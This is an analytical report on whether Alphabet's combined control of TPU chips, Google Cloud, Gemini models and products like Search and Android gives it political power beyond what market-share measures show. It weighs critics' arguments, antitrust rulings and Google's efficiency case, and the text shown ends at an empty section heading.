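# Alphabet's combined control of AI chips, cloud, Gemini and Android as a case of concentrated power

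## Alphabet's chips, cloud, models and products, and what counts as political power

Alphabet Inc., the American company that owns Google, designs its own chips for artificial intelligence (AI), rents out computing power from its data centres, trains the Gemini family of AI models, and runs several of the world's most widely used consumer products, including Google Search, the Android phone system and YouTube. Many companies compete with Alphabet in one of these businesses, but very few are in all of them. This raises the political question, alongside the commercial one, of whether a single owner of the chips, computing power, models and consumer products can affect what citizens and governments know and do in ways that its size in each market would not reveal.

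Advertising still pays for most of Alphabet's business. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's revenue was $127.58 billion, up 25 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion, about half. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other organisations, brought in $30.71 billion, or 24 percent of revenue, up from roughly 15 percent a year earlier. Operating profit rose to $40.58 billion, but net income fell, largely because Alphabet lost money on its shares in other companies after a large gain the year before.

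Alphabet is spending heavily to expand. In July 2026 it raised its investment forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* (2026). That is close to half of its 2025 revenue, which passed $400 billion for the first time (Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*).

A "stack" is a set of technologies in which each layer runs on the one below. In this report, a full-stack company is one that owns AI chips, a cloud, frontier models (the most capable of their time) and the products through which people use them. Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, credited the company's "full-stack approach" for its results. Ben Kessler, who runs a firm that partners with Google Cloud, told the trade journalist Mark Haranas that "nobody else has that" (Haranas (2026),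 in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Kessler has a commercial interest in saying so, and his claim is somewhat overstated. Microsoft and Amazon also design AI chips, run larger clouds than Google's and train their own models, but neither has a phone system or a search engine with anything like Google's reach.

### From the chip to the screen

An AI model needs computing power at two stages. Training builds the model from data by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and each request uses more computing power. Google's chip for both stages is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and the current generation has one version for training (TPU 8t) and another for inference (TPU 8i). The main rival is Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are used by most of the AI industry.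 Google also buys Nvidia's GPUs and rents them out alongside its own chips.

The size of the TPU business is hard to give as a single figure because Google keeps many of the chips for its own work and rents out others by the hour. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in October 2026 that the division had over 100 significant TPU customers and now places TPU systems in customers' own data centres. Previously, customers had to use them in Google's. Google Cloud also supplies TPUs through other providers, including the software and cloud company Oracle and a newer firm, Crux AI. Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth, Haranas reports, but most Cloud revenue still came from the ordinary rental business.

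That rental business is the second layer. A cloud provider owns the buildings, machines and networks, and its customers pay for storage and computing as they use them. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimates that companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. It puts Google's share at 16 percent, behind Amazon Web Services (AWS) at 26 percent and Microsoft at 19 percent. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the estimates for each firm. Google Cloud's reported revenue is a slightly different measure because it also includes Workspace, the company's office software.

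Alphabet also has a large backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. It stood at $567.7 billion at the end of September, including $16.8 billion from a single contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The whole backlog equals more than four years of Cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate. Alphabet has in turn committed $924.4 billion to purchases, including chips, servers and electricity, according to Rijo.

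Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, builds the third layer, the Gemini models, which read and produce text, images, sound and video. They come in several sizes, including the cheap, quick Flash models and the large, recent Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Selected cybersecurity experts get access to Carbon before its wider release. Google DeepMind's main competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and several Chinese developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

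The Gemini app, a chatbot and assistant, reached one billion users by October 2026, which Pichai described as the fastest growth of any Google product (Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*). It had 750 million in February. Nearly 90 percent of the hundred largest American companies use Gemini Enterprise, a platform for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). Software developers also connect their own programs directly to the models. In the second quarter, that traffic ran at about 22 billion tokens (pieces of text of roughly a word or less) a minute, up from 16 billion the quarter before (Pichai, 2026, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google also gives away a family of smaller models, Gemma, which has more than 900 million downloads. Unlike Gemini, a downloaded Gemma model can run without Google's continuing cooperation.

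Alphabet's products are its oldest layer and the one most people know. Google Search handles about nine in ten general web searches worldwide, by the usual traffic estimates. Microsoft's Bing is a distant second, and chatbots such as ChatGPT now compete for many of the same questions. Search itself has become partly a chatbot. AI Overviews are answers that Google's models write above the list of links, and AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation. AI Mode had over a billion monthly users by July 2026 (Pichai), and Google had already reported more than two billion for AI Overviews in mid-2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people have to open AI Mode, whereas Overviews appear automatically. Google is merging both with ordinary Search. Queries in AI Mode run about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five involves voice, images or documents,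 according to Kanchwala's report on Pichai's October remarks.

Android runs on roughly seven in ten of the world's smartphones. Apple's iOS runs on nearly all the others and has the larger share in the United States. Google licenses Android to phone makers such as Samsung, and earns money from the Play app store and from the Google apps that come with most Android phones. Google's Chrome browser accounts for around two thirds of web browsing, ahead of Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Edge. Android and Chrome matter more because people use them to reach apps and websites than because of the money they earn directly.

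YouTube competes with TikTok and Instagram for short videos and with Netflix for evening viewing. Its advertising revenue was $11.2 billion in the third quarter, and it leads all streaming services in the United States by time watched on television sets (Kanchwala). More than 1.7 billion people watched videos related to the football World Cup on YouTube during the 2026 tournament, and in June over 140 million used a Gemini feature that answers questions about the video on the screen (Pichai). Workspace is Google's office suite, which includes Gmail, Docs, Drive, Calendar and Meet video calls. Google has said that Workspace has more than three billion users, including those with free accounts. Microsoft's office software is the main alternative, especially in large organisations and governments.

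### How economists measure concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives large firms extra weight. A market with one seller scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

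The Synergy figures in Haranas allow a worked example. The table takes the five largest cloud providers.

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 (%) | Share, Q3 2026 (%) | Square, 2025 | Square, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29 | 26 | 841 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 19 | 400 | 361 |
| Google | 13 | 16 | 169 | 256 |
| Oracle | 3 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 69 | 69 | 1,435 | 1,325 |

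Smaller firms add little to the index. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, has 3 percent of the market and contributes 9 points, while Anthropic has 2 percent and contributes 4. Including all the named firms, the index for 2026 is about 1,360, well under the American threshold. By this measure, the cloud market became less concentrated in the same year that Google Cloud doubled its revenue. The five leaders hold the same 69 percent as a year ago, but Google gained share while AWS lost it, so their shares are more even. In search, by contrast, a firm with 90 percent of the market adds 8,100 points on its own.

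The HHI measures concentration in one market at a time, so it cannot show whether it matters that one company owns businesses in several markets. Google's 256 points in the cloud table would be the same if Google Cloud belonged to a firm with no phones, search engine or AI models.

### Defaults and access

Much of the argument about Alphabet concerns how its chips, cloud, models and products connect, and regulators have terms for these connections. One is "default", the option a person gets without choosing, such as the search engine already set on a new phone or the assistant that opens when the phone's owner holds down a button. The owner can usually change a default, but how many people do so is an empirical question.

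Self-preferencing means favoring one's own services over rivals' on a platform one controls, as when a search engine lists its owner's flight-booking service above better-matched competitors. Interoperability means that rivals' products can use the same system features as the platform owner's products. On a phone, for example, an assistant may need to hear a spoken command while the screen is off, or read what another app is displaying. If only the owner's assistant can do these things, a competitor's assistant is a worse product however good its model is.

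In the European Union both practices fall under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that puts special duties on large platforms the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Google. The DMA sets out in advance what a gatekeeper must and must not do, whereas under ordinary competition law an authority mostly has to prove harm after the event. Alphabet's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include a $1.0 billion charge for two DMA fines, both of which Google appealed in October (Rijo).

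### Market share and political capacity

Market share is the portion of a market that a firm serves. A bakery that sells six of every ten loaves in a town has a share of 60 percent. Political capacity is the ability to change what citizens, officials or other organisations can know, do or refuse, whether or not anybody uses that ability. Suppose the town has one meeting hall, and a caretaker has the only key. The caretaker has no share of any market but can decide whether the opposition holds its meeting, which the baker cannot do despite a large market share.

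The words "whether or not anybody uses it" guard against one of two common mistakes about power that the philosopher Peter Morriss described in *Power* (1987), which is to equate a power with its exercise. The caretaker has the power to lock the hall even in a year when every group that asks gets in. The other mistake is to equate a power with the resources behind it. Alphabet's sixteen percent of the cloud market, billion users and backlog of half a trillion dollars are resources. They may enable its managers to do a good deal politically or rather little, and a claim either way needs evidence.

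Each verb in the definition refers to a different kind of effect. Knowing covers cases such as a voter who asks a phone when the polling station closes and reads only the answer at the top of the screen. Whoever decides how the system writes that answer can change what the voter knows and, across enough phones, could change turnout. Doing applies more to organisations. A hospital or ministry that keeps its records in a provider's data centres depends on that provider for its daily work, as does an AI laboratory that trains its models there.

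The least obvious of these capacities is making it hard for others to refuse. A city government with fifteen years of mail and documents in one company's office software is legally free to reject that company's new terms. But if moving everything elsewhere would take a year and a budget the city does not have, the city has little practical freedom to refuse. The company then has power over the city without having threatened it.

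A company can have one of these without the others. It can also gain a capacity without wanting it, by making something popular.

### Four questions about any capacity

Claims about Alphabet's power often combine several points that need separate evidence, and four questions help to distinguish them. The simplest is whether Alphabet has the capacity to produce the claimed effect. Evidence for this could be an experiment, an internal document or a past case that shows the effect occurring. It is not enough to show that a firm could in principle alter its search results, because the altered results might not change anyone's vote. Nor is it enough to show that customers depend on a supplier, because the supplier might be unable to cut them off without ruinous loss to itself.

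Alphabet may well have a capacity that a company with only one of these layers would also have. A useful test is to imagine the chips, cloud, models and products under separate owners, with everything else unchanged. The combination effect is the part of the capacity that would disappear. An independent search company could still rewrite its answer about polling hours, so that capacity would remain largely intact. An assistant that comes preset on the phone, reads the phone owner's mail and answers using its maker's own model is a better candidate for a combination effect, because it draws on several layers at once.

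Even there, separate owners can achieve some of the same combinations by contract. A phone maker can license another company's model, and a cloud company can install another company's chips, as Oracle is now doing with TPUs. If independent firms could reach the same arrangement on similar terms, the combination effect is small. It is larger where the layers share something that firms rarely sell to one another, such as personal data, early access to unreleased models, or priority when computing is scarce.

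The third question is whether anyone has used this capacity for ends beyond commerce. Self-preferencing in shopping search may be unlawful and may hurt rivals badly, but its purpose is to make money. Demoting a party's website to affect an election, or withholding a service to make a government change a law, would have a political purpose. Some cases are harder to classify. A company that lobbies against regulation uses political methods for commercial motives, and a purely commercial decision can still change what millions of people read about an election. In such cases it helps to look for evidence of purpose and effect separately. A clean record is evidence of how the present managers have behaved, but later managers could act differently.

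The last question is who could stop Alphabet. Outside the company, the candidates are courts, regulators, legislatures, competitors, and customers who leave. Inside it, they are the board, the staff and the shareholders, though Alphabet's founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. It matters whether each of these would notice, whether they have the authority to act, and how long they would take, which is easy to overlook. The European Commission fined Google in 2018 over its Android contracts with phone makers. Google had to change those contracts within months, but the payment of the $5.2 billion fine appears in Alphabet's accounts for 2026 (Rijo).

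## The case that the combination gives Alphabet a distinct kind of power

Alphabet's critics argue that owning the chips, cloud, models and products together gives it a kind of power that no company with only one of them has. Most of the people who write about Google in detail are competition lawyers and campaigners, whose main subject is markets. Writers on the political power of technology companies usually have the whole industry in mind. The full argument draws on both groups and runs as follows:

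1. The layers reinforce one another. Money, data and computing power from one help to build the next, and the products carry the result to users.
2. Together the layers give Alphabet capacities that no single layer would give.
3. Some of those capacities reach beyond commerce, to what citizens know and what governments and other organisations can do or refuse.
4. A few people direct them, and hardly anyone can hold those people to account.
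5. Ordinary competition law looks at one market at a time and so misses the whole.

If all five are true, Alphabet has political power that its market shares do not measure and that remedies aimed at single markets leave in place.

The first four claims are mainly factual, though calling an effect political also takes some judgement. The fifth is partly about law and partly arithmetic. The case depends most on the claim about joint capacities, because it concerns the effect of the combination itself. If that claim is false, the others could still be true, but Alphabet would be a very large company with a dominant search engine, which is an older and more familiar problem.

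### Search profits and the AI they paid for

The most detailed account of Google comes from Ramzanali and Thayer, a university policy director and a Washington lawyer. They wrote it for the magazine ProMarket in 2026, after filing a brief in the appeal over Google's search monopoly. They argue that search supplied the money, computing power and data for Google's AI work. Google set up a deep-learning team in 2011 and spent tens of millions of dollars hiring leading researchers. It bought the AI laboratory DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017 eight of its staff published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. Google later used AI to support search in turn. When ChatGPT caught it unprepared in late 2022, Google could respond by placing AI Overviews above search results that billions of people already read. By May 2026 more than 43 percent of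 Google searches returned an AI Overview.

A similar loop operates within search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, chiefly through contracts that made it the exclusive preset search engine on browsers and phones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes the loop. More queries bring more data about what people click on, and the data improve the results. Better results attract users and advertising, and the revenue pays for more preset positions, which bring in more queries. Google spent $26.3 billion on those positions in 2021. The department's lawyers worry that Google will use the "same anticompetitive playbook" against AI products that might otherwise threaten Google Search.

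The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, argues in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that Google is already using its payments and its search index to entrench itself in generative AI, the market that Mehta hoped would discipline it. The group's press release, *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), puts Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market at nearly 30 percent, up from 7 percent in December 2024. Gemini's share could also have grown because the product got better. Ramzanali and Thayer themselves report that Gemini 3 was good enough in November 2025 to make OpenAI's chief executive declare a "code red".

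Ramzanali and Thayer also say that Google accumulated its cash, computing power and data illegally. Mehta made the narrower finding that the contracts helped to maintain the monopoly. He did not work out how large Google would have been without them, and the Justice Department says the law did not require him to. The difference matters a good deal for the choice of remedy but less for political power, because search profits would have paid for AI in the same way if Google had earned all of them lawfully.

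### What the layers can do together

Owning layers that support one another makes a company richer, but critics also need to show that it lets the company do something new. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a general argument that distinguishes Amazon, Microsoft and Google from cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. These three also have data, skilled staff and established products through which AI can reach users. The institute calls control over these routes to users "ecosystem power", and argues that companies with both the routes and data centres gain however the technology develops. They own the scarce supply if computing power stays scarce, and if models become cheap and interchangeable, profits move to whoever owns the data centres and products, leaving firms with only a model to sell in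 trouble.

Ramzanali and Thayer argue that Alphabet also gains when its rivals succeed. Google is one of the largest investors in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing, and OpenAI now uses Google Cloud too. Alphabet profits from its own product if Gemini comes out ahead, but if Claude or ChatGPT does, it still collects payment for computing, and in Anthropic's case it also owns shares. "Google wins either way", they write. Competition disciplines a company largely through the fear of losing, and a company with a stake in several likely winners has less to fear. But profiting from a rival's success is different from directing the rival. For that profit to become power over a rival, the rival must find it difficult to switch to another computing supplier.

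In *Google's Proprietary AI Chips and a Playbook for Stopping Private Equity*, FitzGerald (2026) explains that the combination might give Alphabet a distinct kind of power because developers have to adapt their software to the chips it runs on. A company that has written its code for TPUs would therefore find it very expensive to switch. FitzGerald, who writes for the antimonopoly Open Markets Institute, also objected in February 2026 that customers could get TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Customers who rely on TPUs still depend on Google, although its newer arrangements with customers and other providers have loosened the tie to its cloud.

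Alphabet could also exert power by rationing access to Gemini. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, Meta used Gemini so heavily that Google began to cap its use. But a developer with only a model and rented computers might also have had to limit such a heavy user, so the cap is better evidence of Meta's dependence than of any power Alphabet gains by combining its businesses.

Alphabet's data may set it apart more than its computing power does. Bergen and Purnell (2025) write in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* that Google's search index, Android phones and YouTube supply model-building material that Google "often keeps for itself". A rival developer can rent computing power from several companies but cannot buy equivalent data so easily.

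### From commerce to politics

All of this could be true of a company that sought only profit and had no effect on politics. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026), a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, reviewed research and legal material on human rights in the European Union. He argues that market power can turn into "private governance", in which a company's contract terms and technical choices work like rules for people who had no say in them. Such terms can determine what research a customer may do with a model, what content is acceptable, or when the company may suspend an account.

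Marciniak sees the greatest risk to rights where four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody offers an effective review. Size alone does not meet these conditions, and Marciniak says that concentration is not in itself a violation of human rights.

By closing her account, Google could shut a self-employed translator out of her mail, files, calendar and video channel, whereas an ordinary mail provider could shut only her mailbox. This is a real effect of combination, but it comes entirely from owning several products, and the chips and AI models don't add to it.

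In *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search*, the Open Markets Institute argues that search, as the foundation of Google's newer AI products, gives the company "enormous influence over how people discover information" and over how publishers reach readers. How much this influence changes people's opinions is an empirical question.

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2017) argues that market power increases both a company's ability to influence politics and its need to. He rejects the standard economic view of a firm as a bundle of contracts with no authority over anyone. Contracts and laws never settle in advance who gets what in every situation, he says, so a large firm can press regulators and legislators for more of what is left unsettled. Market power can make that pressure more effective. For example, an official may take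 an unspoken promise of a future job more seriously if the firm will obviously still be there in ten years. A firm with market power also has more to lose, and so more reason to fear what a government might take.

Zingales calls the danger a "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power and that power brings in more money. One of his examples is the East India Company, founded in 1600 with a monopoly meant to last 15 years. It kept at least part of that monopoly for 233 years through lobbying, bribes and a large loan to the British Treasury.

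In his account, how far the circle goes depends on conditions outside the market, such as independent courts, campaign finance laws and the state of the media. The media condition strengthens the case against Alphabet in particular. An oil company or a bank generally has to seek favourable coverage from newspapers it doesn't own, but Alphabet runs the search engine and the video site through which many voters reach the news. One of the checks on its political influence therefore depends partly on its own products.

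Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that companies like Google get political power from their users. People who rely on a service every day will oppose rules that threaten it, and politicians fear that opposition, so they avoid proposing such rules. Culpepper and Thelen call this "platform power", and it does not depend on lobbying. The company has the support of much of the public, unlike an electricity monopoly, whose customers want the state to keep its prices down. Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying and donations or by politicians' fear that firms will invest elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen thought that neither fully explained the position of companies like Google, which employed relatively few people and were not going to stop investing in their platforms because of a regulation.

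One very popular product is enough for platform power, so the theory does not by itself support a combination effect. But Alphabet's other layers have grown since Culpepper and Thelen wrote. Its products give it loyal users, and its plan to invest around $200 billion in a single year also gives it an older kind of leverage, because it can build large data centres elsewhere if a government displeases it. This is one of the more plausible ways the combination could add political power, though Amazon and Microsoft can make much the same threat.

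Culpepper and Thelen expect users' loyalty and platforms' power to weaken when an issue makes people think as citizens rather than consumers, as happened to Facebook over privacy and elections.

Companies can also influence how legislators understand a technology. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and she argues that their accounts made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. This is evidence about the industry more than about Alphabet, because companies that sell only AI models can also send witnesses.

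Zingales writes that the largest corporations have concentrated economic and political power in a few people "who are hardly accountable to anyone". He says this is because boards almost never lose elections and hostile takeovers have nearly disappeared in the United States. Alphabet is an extreme case because its founders hold a majority of the votes and could block any takeover. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's main report, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write of "tech oligarchs" and argue that treating the industry as "simply a collection of firms" misses key sources of their power. But they also call that power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption".

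### What market share misses

Counting firms one market at a time can leave out relevant information, as a simple calculation shows. If four layers (chips, cloud, models and products) each have five equal firms, every firm has 20 percent of its layer, and the HHI of each layer is 5 × 20² = 2,000, a little above the American threshold.

An AI service needs a supplier from each of four layers. Suppose that a company has a 20 percent share of each layer it operates in, and that buyers choose each supplier independently. A company in one layer then supplies 20 percent of services. A company in all four supplies at least one layer of 59 percent of services, because buyers choose other suppliers for every layer in 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of cases.

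| Owners of the twenty businesses | Number of companies | HHI of each layer | Services in which the widest-reaching company has a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty single-layer companies | 20 | 2,000 | 20% |
| One full-stack company and sixteen single-layer companies | 17 | 2,000 | 59% |
| Five full-stack companies | 5 | 2,000 | 59% |

If the full-stack company's customers instead buy all four layers from it as a package, it is involved in only 20 percent of services but controls those from end to end. The index is 2,000 in either case, and it would not change if four firms from different layers merged into one.

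This shows only that the HHI would not detect a combination effect, not that one exists. The index would also stay the same if one company held a fifth of each of the markets for bread, umbrellas, bicycles and paint, and few people would worry about that company's political power.

Marciniak concludes that competition authorities should assess the whole network of dependencies instead of treating each layer as a separate market. Ramzanali and Thayer reach a similar view from Google's record and want to break the company up. Authorities in the United States and Europe have found violations in advertising, app stores, mobile operating systems and shopping results, and have responded mostly with fines and orders to change particular practices. Meanwhile, Gemini became the fourteenth Google product with a billion monthly users.

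Competition law is somewhat more flexible than the critics suggest. At a 2025 hearing, Mehta told the government he was "not sure" AI "quite fits" the definition of the search market, according to PYMNTS's *Justice Department Says Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Should Consider AI Tools*. His order nevertheless allows certain AI companies to benefit from the search data it requires Google to share. Google objects on appeal that generative AI was not part of the markets in the case. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that Google itself proposed applying some of the order's prohibitions to AI. It also cites the earlier Microsoft case, in which the appeals court upheld Microsoft's duty to disclose technical information to makers of server systems, even though its failure to do so had played no role in the finding of liability.

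In both cases the court began with a monopoly in one market and extended its remedy to another to restore competition in the first, without examining the whole company. The Department's cross-appeal seeks a ban on Google's search-related payments to phone makers, carriers and browser companies, and would not affect its TPUs, its cloud or its stake in Anthropic. A case that began with those businesses would also need to establish a violation there, and Alphabet's shares are modest, at 16 percent of the cloud market and, by an estimate for December 2025 that Ramzanali and Thayer cite, 21 percent of the revenue from selling developers access to AI models.

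## The case that Alphabet is held in check or that the power lies elsewhere

People who think that critics exaggerate Alphabet's power can also start from its modest shares of the cloud and model markets. They make four arguments, some of which are hard to reconcile. Google's executives and lawyers say that competitors keep the company in check, and that owning several layers makes its products cheaper and better. Some economists agree that a few organisations dominate the AI industry, but find the worst concentration further up the supply chain, among chip manufacturers and mineral refiners. Some scholars of international politics argue that states are more powerful than companies of any size.

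### Rivals that grew without Google's products

The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence against the idea that owning all four layers lets Alphabet decide who succeeds in AI. Alphabet already owned them when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had been building TPUs for about eight years, ran a cloud, employed many of the leading AI researchers and controlled Search, Android and Chrome. OpenAI had no phone operating system, browser or search engine. It released ChatGPT on a website, and by October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users. Anthropic grew mainly by selling Claude to businesses and software developers, whose choice of tools depends little on what comes preset on a phone.

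Anthropic has since become a very large buyer of computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing describes about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Less than a third went to serving customers, whose payments cover that expense, and most of the rest went to research and development. At that rate of spending, the contracts would last about 45 years, so they reflect the growth Anthropic expects more than its present size.

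Google's lawyers cited the rise of such companies in the search case, and Judge Mehta accepted part of the point in 2025 when he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. In July 2026 Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was losing the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). Dias (2026) argues in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google* that Google has the data, chips and distribution to win in AI, but so did Microsoft, and Google's incentives may lead it to protect Search when it should be disrupting it. Search advertising brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, so its managers have good reason to be careful.

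Chatbot users can also switch easily, since trying another chatbot takes a minute and is usually free. Gemini's rapid gain in market share is evidence that people do switch, even if many of them switched to Google.

Google has been much harder to displace in search. Journalists speculated in 2008 that a start-up called Cuil would end Google, then speculated the same about Wolfram Alpha in 2009 and Apple's Siri in 2011. Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Xinhua). Microsoft financed and hosted OpenAI, while Amazon and Google did the same for Anthropic. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore shows that an AI developer can do without Google's consumer products, but not that it can do without a large cloud company.

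Competition also restrains some uses of power better than others. People could leave if Google made its answers noticeably worse, but they would have no reason to leave over a slight slant they had not noticed.

### Google's case for owning the whole stack

Pichai and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, present the combination as good engineering. In July 2026 Pichai described the company's chips, models, data, security and agent platforms as "all designed to work together". He said improvements to software and hardware had cut the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest since launch. Three months earlier he had reported that core AI responses in Search cost over 30 percent less since Google moved them to Gemini 3.

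Economists' standard explanation for why common ownership can lower prices is double marginalisation. When two monopolists in a supply chain each add a profit margin, customers pay more than they would pay a single owner. Suppose customers buy 100 − p hours of computing at p dollars an hour, and chips and cloud cost nothing to produce. A single owner earns p(100 − p), which is highest at $50 an hour, with 50 hours sold.

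If the two businesses are separate, the chip maker charges the cloud company w dollars for each hour. The cloud company earns (p − w)(100 − p), so its best price is (100 + w)/2, and it sells (100 − w)/2 hours. The chip maker therefore earns w(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is $50. Customers then pay $75 and buy only 25 hours. The two companies together earn $1,875, while the single owner earns $2,500, so both the customers and the owners do better under integration.

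The benefit is smaller when one of the layers is competitive, as cloud computing partly is. But Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and charges accordingly, and Google avoids Nvidia's margin whenever it uses a TPU. Kurian said in September 2026 that Google's own chips pay for themselves in half the time that GPUs take (Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*). Some outside evidence also suggests a cost advantage. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that in a test by their chip research firm, SemiAnalysis, Google's seventh-generation TPU gave up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than two recent Nvidia chips. The test used one open Chinese model and simple, single question-and-answer exchanges, so the advantage may be different in other work.

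Kurian gave two further reasons in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. The first is that people ask chatbots and search engines fewer questions at night, so chips that served only Google would often be idle. Google can sell the spare hours to other companies, and the larger volume gets it better terms from manufacturers. The second is that the complicated tasks business customers give Gemini help improve it. Cloud staff sit beside the DeepMind team and feed those kinds of task back into the model's training.

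The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether Google still benefited when Anthropic, a large TPU customer, took business from Gemini. Kurian answered that Google was a "platform player" that sold each part of its stack separately and did not see this as "zero sum". On this account, Google has a commercial reason to keep supplying its rivals, because their payments help fund its own research.

That reason is weaker when chips are scarce, because a TPU that is training Gemini cannot train Claude at the same time. Pichai said in July that Google was still short of computing capacity. He told investors that Google's first priority in allocating TPUs was its own need to compete at the frontier of AI development (Haranas (2026), in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*).

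Lower costs are a good reason to be wary of breaking Alphabet up, but they do not show that it lacks power, since a more efficient company may well become more powerful.

### Chokepoints further up the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the public debate focuses on the wrong layers. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, measured the concentration of AI's main inputs with the HHI, the sum of squared market shares, using figures available in July 2026. He used firms' shares for every input except minerals, for which he used countries' shares. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, he counted them in the market total but did not square their combined share, so each score is a minimum. The score of 8,100 for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, is the square of 90, the percentage held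 by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
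| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

EUV lithography machines print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes them. The markets for AI models and cloud services both score below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, while several of the physical inputs score three to five times that level. Akimitsu concludes that the competitive risk is greatest in the markets regulators examine least.

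He also explains why a cheap material can matter so much. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ percent. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add only about 0.1 percent. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at all, so the danger is losing the supply. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

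Alphabet is exposed to these chokepoints too. Google designs its TPUs but relies on TSMC to manufacture them and on a handful of companies for their memory, so even a "full-stack" company owns only the upper layers of the stack.

The low scores for the upper layers should be treated with some caution. Akimitsu's figure for models comes from one day of July data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 66 percent of activity there. Requests made to Gemini through Google's own app or Search do not pass through OpenRouter. In the consumer chatbot market, Gemini's share of nearly 30 percent would alone add almost 900 points, and ChatGPT's larger share would bring the total to around 1,800 or above. Akimitsu acknowledges that his model figure is a stand-in and that his cloud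 figure uses revenue in place of computing capacity.

His stack also ends with the models, leaving out search engines, browsers and phone operating systems, where Alphabet is strongest. Google's share of about nine in ten general searches produces the same 8,100 points as TSMC's share of packaging, and Android and iOS together give phone systems a score of more than 5,500. With these products added, the table would show concentration falling from lithography to models and then rising steeply.

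The two kinds of concentration also matter for different reasons. TSMC has great power over what other organisations can do, since it could stop Alphabet from getting new chips, but it has no influence over the answers voters read on their phones.

### Counting links between layers

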